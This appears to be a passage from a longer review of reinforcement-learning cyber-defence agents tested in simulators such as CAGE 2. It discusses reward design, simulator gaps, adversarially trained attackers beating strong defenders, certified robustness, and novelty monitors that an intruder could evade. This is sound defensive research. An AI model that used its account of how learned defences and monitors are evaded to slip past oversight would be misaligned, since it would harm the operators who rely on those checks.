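Much of the evidence comes from CybORG, a simulator for training attack and defence agents, and from the CAGE challenges, public competitions that use it. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the agent defends 13 machines in three groups. The first group has five user computers, the second has three servers and the defender's machine, and the third has three more computers and the operational server, whose service the attacker wants to disrupt. The attacker starts with access to one user computer. Attacker and defender each take one action per step, usually for 100 steps.

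In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024), the defender observes four bits for each machine, two for the type of activity and two for how far the attacker has compromised the machine. The resulting 52 bits allow about 4.5 × 10^15 observations, although only a small fraction of them occur. The defender never sees the attacker's actions directly. It chooses among 145 actions, including monitoring the network, analysing a machine, placing a decoy, removing malicious software and restoring a machine to a safe state.

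The challenge includes two scripted attackers. B-line has the network's layout in advance and goes straight for the operational server. Meander takes over one group of machines at a time.

The best reward a defender can earn is zero. According to Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, each step pays

−0.1 × (C − 1) − S − R − 10 × D.

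Here, C is the number of compromised computers and S the number of compromised servers. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine, which interrupts its users, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts a service. If the attacker has compromised four user computers and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the reward for that step is −0.3 − 1 − 1 = −2.3.

These weights contain judgements about security. One disruption carries the same penalty as ten restores. If an intruder could do nothing more with a user's computer, restoring it would reduce the total penalty only if the intruder would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps. A hospital and a software company might disagree about both judgements.

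Such agents are still a long way from defending real networks by themselves. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK defence programme that tried to move an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and real hardware. The programme had some success, but only after significant engineering effort. All the network-defence results below come from simulators.

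### A perfect reward with an intruder in the network

Most studies judge a defence agent by its average reward. For example, *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with advice from a language model improved the average reward against B-line in CAGE 2 from −21.5 to −17.9. By the formula above, this gain of 3.6 could mean three or four fewer restores per episode or about one fewer disruption in every three episodes, and a network's owner would want to know which.

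Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, instead measured what happened to the network. Simulators usually record the network's state only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, they don't record the takeover. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and used the higher number.

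Most of the experiments used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, with an attacker that attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. When the attacker moved first, some agents earned the maximum reward of 100 over 100 steps even though the attacker took over a machine in nine steps out of ten. No agent could have done better in that setting, but anyone who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the network was never breached.

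Bates and colleagues compared five rewards on networks of 2 to 50 machines. For each setting, they trained 25 agents and tested each over 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step, with the average for the worst 5% of cases in brackets. PPO is the policy-gradient method also used in the pricing experiments.

| Reward per step | PPO | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
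| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 (2.87) | 1.48 (2.38) |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 (2.16) | 1.12 (1.50) |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 (10.90) | 5.98 (7.16) |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 (6.60) | 3.80 (4.22) |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus costs for actions | 6.21 (6.52) | 5.44 (5.91) |

The two rewards for a clean network produced the best agents by both measures, while the reward that only punished total defeat produced the riskiest agents. As an agent improves, total defeat becomes rare and the agent has little left to learn from. Rewards for a clean network avoid this problem because the network starts each episode clean, so the agent encounters the reward immediately. Bates and colleagues don't claim that such simple rewards would work as well in fields where the desired state is hard to reach.

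An agent's performance also depends heavily on luck in training, which the averages don't show. On the 50-machine network, with the order of moves randomised, PPO agents with the second reward left an average of 18.04 machines compromised, while the best of the 25 left 0.94.

The results were less one-sided in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with some faults corrected. PPO agents rewarded only for a clean network left slightly fewer machines compromised than agents trained on CAGE's standard reward (1.29 against 1.41). But in the worst 5% of cases they left more compromised (3.11 against 2.02), and the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. However, they mostly confined the attacker to user computers. Bates and colleagues consider this policy better aligned with security goals, but an operator who cares most about keeping the service running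 could reasonably prefer the agents trained on the standard reward.

The count of compromised machines also leaves out the disruption caused by the defence. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, PPO agents with either clean-network reward restored a machine in all 100 steps. This is harmless in a simulator without users, but on a real network it would constantly interrupt people's work.

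### What the simulators leave out

Hicks and colleagues describe several simulator faults, based on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. One is a lack of legitimate user traffic, which can lead an agent to learn a defence that blocks everyone. Some simulators also provide "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines that no real monitoring tool could produce. An agent that relies on this list may do very well in training but fail as soon as it has to work from ordinary alerts.

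The treatment of time is just as artificial. Real attackers don't take turns with defenders, and restoring a server takes much longer than reading a log. An intruder may also stay hidden for months, but an agent trained in 100-step episodes never has to deal with consequences that appear after the last step.

These are expert judgements, and Hicks and colleagues don't measure how far each fault distorts the results. Bates and colleagues did test the order of moves. PPO agents with the best reward left 0.9 machines compromised per step when the attacker always moved first, but 4.5 when the order was random. Bates and Hicks worked on both papers, so the workshop's advice to use simple rewards doesn't independently support the experiments.

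The specialists also warned against training only with scripted attackers, because the resulting defences tend to fail when the attacker changes strategy.

### Opponents trained to win

Research on games had already shown that a strong policy can do very badly against an opponent that targets it. In 2017, Huang and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes to the screen could sharply reduce the scores of trained Atari agents, including deep Q-networks. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. These opponents lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, revealing a weakness that had not shown in its results against ordinary opponents.

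Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in 2024. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. This is discouraging for network defence because Go programs should be easier to defend. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the simulator is exact.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) reports a similar test on two strong CAGE 2 defenders: CardiffUni, which won the original competition, and KEEP, which uses a newer type of neural network designed to cope with different layouts. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against each defender, first with the original attacker actions and then with new ones added. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

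| Defender | Attacker's actions | Scripted attackers | Attacker trained on CAGE's reward | Attacker trained on a more detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | original | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | original and new | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | original and new | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni had a perfect record against the scripted attackers but lost control of the server two-thirds of the time to an attacker that used no new actions. The result also depended on how well the researchers trained the attacker. A tester who stopped after the first trained attacker would have reported disruption in only 3% of steps. KEEP's zero in the third row therefore shows only that it withstood these particular attackers.

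Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against the stronger attackers. Disruption fell to between 0 and 8% of steps, though reward against the old scripted attackers also fell slightly. This is useful if a security team learns of a new kind of attack and wants to update its agent. But Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained agent against the same attackers it had trained on. They don't report training a new attacker against it, which is the test that the repaired Go programs failed.

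### A certified choice and an unprotected episode

A mathematical guarantee could end this contest between attackers and defenders, at least for attacks that use false or distorted inputs. To certify a Q-network's choice, an engineer calculates lower and upper bounds on each action's Q-value that hold for every input within a set distance of the observed one. Bound propagation, a method for proving properties of networks, can supply these bounds. The choice is certified if the chosen action's lower bound is higher than the upper bound of every other action.

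Suppose a defence agent has three actions, and the attacker can shift the input by at most 0.05 or 0.10. The numbers are illustrative.

| Action | Q-value | Bounds for shifts up to 0.05 | Bounds for shifts up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | −4.0 | −4.6 to −3.4 | −5.2 to −2.8 |
| remove | −3.0 | −3.5 to −2.5 | −4.0 to −2.0 |
| restore | −2.0 | −2.3 to −1.7 | −2.6 to −1.4 |

The agent chooses to restore the machine. For shifts up to 0.05, restoring is worth at least −2.3, while removing the software is worth at most −2.5 and monitoring at most −3.4, so no shift of that size can change the choice. For shifts up to 0.10, restoring might be worth only −2.6 and removing as much as −2.0. These bounds overlap, so the certificate fails, but as with the toy dosing network, the overlap doesn't prove that the choice can change. If the bounds widen in proportion to the shift, as they do here,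 the certificate holds for any shift below 0.0625.

Lütjens, Everett and How proposed in 2019 that an agent should choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the example, the agent would still restore the machine at 0.10, because that action's lower bound of −2.6 is higher than the others' −4.0 and −5.2. Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained deep Q-networks to keep their choices stable. Under attack in several Atari games, these networks kept much more of their score than ordinary ones.

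In CAGE 2 the inputs are bits, so an engineer can count changes instead of measuring distances. If an attacker can falsify at most three of the 52 bits, there are 23,479 possible inputs for each observation, and a computer can run the network on all of them. With up to ten bits there are about 20 billion, so the engineer would need bounds. It is harder to decide how many bits an attacker could change, because one action by an intruder may affect a dozen readings while another affects none.

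A certificate for one step doesn't protect a whole episode. If 99% of an agent's choices are certified and the exceptions occur independently, only about 37% of 100-step episodes would be certified throughout, and an attacker would wait for the exceptions. One wrong choice at an uncertified step, such as monitoring a machine that needs restoring, can leave the intruder in place. The network then enters states it would not otherwise have reached, where the agent's choices may be neither certified nor good. If the intruder used that foothold to disrupt the server for the last 50 steps, the agent would lose at least 500 points in CAGE 2.

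To cover a whole episode, the engineer must follow every sequence of events that the permitted shifts could produce. Wu and colleagues (2022) did this to calculate lower bounds on an agent's total reward in games. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the method works best when the shifts could change only a few of the agent's choices.

Even when a whole episode is certified, the certificate covers only false readings. If an attacker tries something new, the agent receives accurate readings of an unfamiliar situation, and the certificate doesn't show that the agent's response is right.

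### Alarms for unfamiliar events

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos built a defence agent that can recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, rather than trying to make it right in every one. It uses a behaviour tree, a set of checks and actions that the agent works through in a fixed order at every step. A security analyst can read the tree, although some of its actions come from learned policies. One policy handles B-line and another handles Meander, and the tree switches between them when the attacker's behaviour changes.

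Samaddar and colleagues recorded about a million steps against each attacker. After each new step, a monitor checks whether the records contain the same combination of previous observation, defender's action and next observation. If they don't, the monitor raises an alarm and the tree restores the affected machine.

With known attackers, the monitor raised a false alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes for Meander and 1 of 1,000 for B-line. If each step lasted a minute, the higher rate would mean one false alarm every four or five days, which a security team could easily handle. But when Samaddar and colleagues also flagged combinations with a recorded probability below 0.00001, alarms occurred in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-line episodes, because an episode's 100 steps usually include at least one of these rare combinations.

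The monitor detected a switch from Meander to B-line at the next step. If the tree restored the affected machine before changing policy, each episode had at most two unfamiliar steps. Without the restore, the new policy started in a situation it had not been trained for, and the alarms continued. When Samaddar and colleagues removed the B-line policy and its records, the monitor still detected the switch but then raised many more alarms, because the agent had no suitable policy to switch to. A person would then have to take over.

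These results are encouraging, but neither attacker tried to avoid the monitor. An intruder whose actions produce only familiar combinations wouldn't trigger it. Real networks also change for ordinary reasons, such as new laptops and software updates, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than in a simulator where only the attack changes anything.

Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) later extended this work in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, adding a network that infers the attacker's last action from the defender's action and two successive observations. They report high accuracy, including when the attacker changes strategy. This could help an analyst understand an attack in progress. But training the network required a record of the attacker's true actions, which they took from the simulator and a real defender would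 not have.

### Changing priorities during an attack

A defence agent can also fail by protecting the wrong machines. Mujtaba and colleagues used an existing variant of CAGE 2 that includes an authentication server, a database and a web server, and left all three out of the reward. As expected, PPO agents trained on that reward ignored them. The researchers then tested whether operators could redirect a trained agent without retraining it.

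Their method, policy shaping, mixes the trained policy with a second one that favours actions protecting the chosen servers:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × protective policy.

A Q-learning agent always takes its highest-valued action, so setting α to 0.5 means choosing with equal probability between that action and the second policy's. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when it observes that an attacker has hit one of the chosen servers, and to 0 otherwise.

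In the 16-machine network, with confidentiality as the priority, the adaptive version cut a weighted measure of damage to the three servers from 0.61 to 0.28, but the CAGE reward fell from −588 to −970. Retraining with a bonus for protecting the servers did better than the adaptive version on both measures, with damage of 0.27 and a reward of −723.

Retraining worked much less well on larger networks. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained agent chose protective actions in only 6% of steps and reduced the damage from 0.59 to 0.48. The adaptive version reduced it to 0.08, but it protected the chosen servers largely by giving up the rest of the network, and its reward was −11,206, compared with −2,102 for the original agent.

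Mujtaba and colleagues also report an alignment score, the share of steps in which the agent takes a protective action. This score is a poor measure of security because it mostly reflects the setting of α. It was about 0.5 when α was 0.5, and 1 when α was 1. The damage figures are more informative. With integrity as the priority, for example, the adaptive version barely reduced the overall damage in the small network and slightly increased it in the 46-machine one.

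The adaptive version also reacts one step late, since it changes policy only after an attacker has attacked a server. It reduced the damage from B-line attackers that were absent from the agents' training, but those attackers followed fixed scripts too. An attacker trained against the switching rule would be a much harder test.

### Fresh attackers and real networks

CardiffUni passed its tests against B-line and Meander and still lost to a trained attacker, so more of those tests can't settle the dispute. In a better experiment, one team would build a complete defender, including its monitor and any certified choices, and then freeze it. Other teams would train new attackers against it in a closed simulator and report how often the attackers succeeded for a given amount of computing. The first team would then retrain the defender, and the other teams would start again.

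The trend over several rounds would matter more than any single result. If attackers needed far more computing to beat the defender each round, that would be good evidence that assurance gained in simulation can accumulate. If new attackers kept succeeding as quickly as the first ones, retraining would only be removing weaknesses already found. As with any directed search for failures, a round without a successful attack wouldn't put a statistical limit on the risk.

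To find out whether the simulator is misleading, researchers would have to run the same defender on an isolated copy of a real network, with ordinary monitoring tools, realistic users and professional security testers. The developers would first publish the simulator's predictions for the number of compromised machines, service downtime and the working hours users would lose while machines were restored. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the predictions held on several networks. If they failed, the agent's record in simulation would be poor evidence of how it performs on a real network, even if no trained attacker had ever beaten it in the simulator.

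As with the vasopressin policy, the trial should also compare the agent with a simple fixed rule, such as restoring any machine where the monitoring tools find an intruder.
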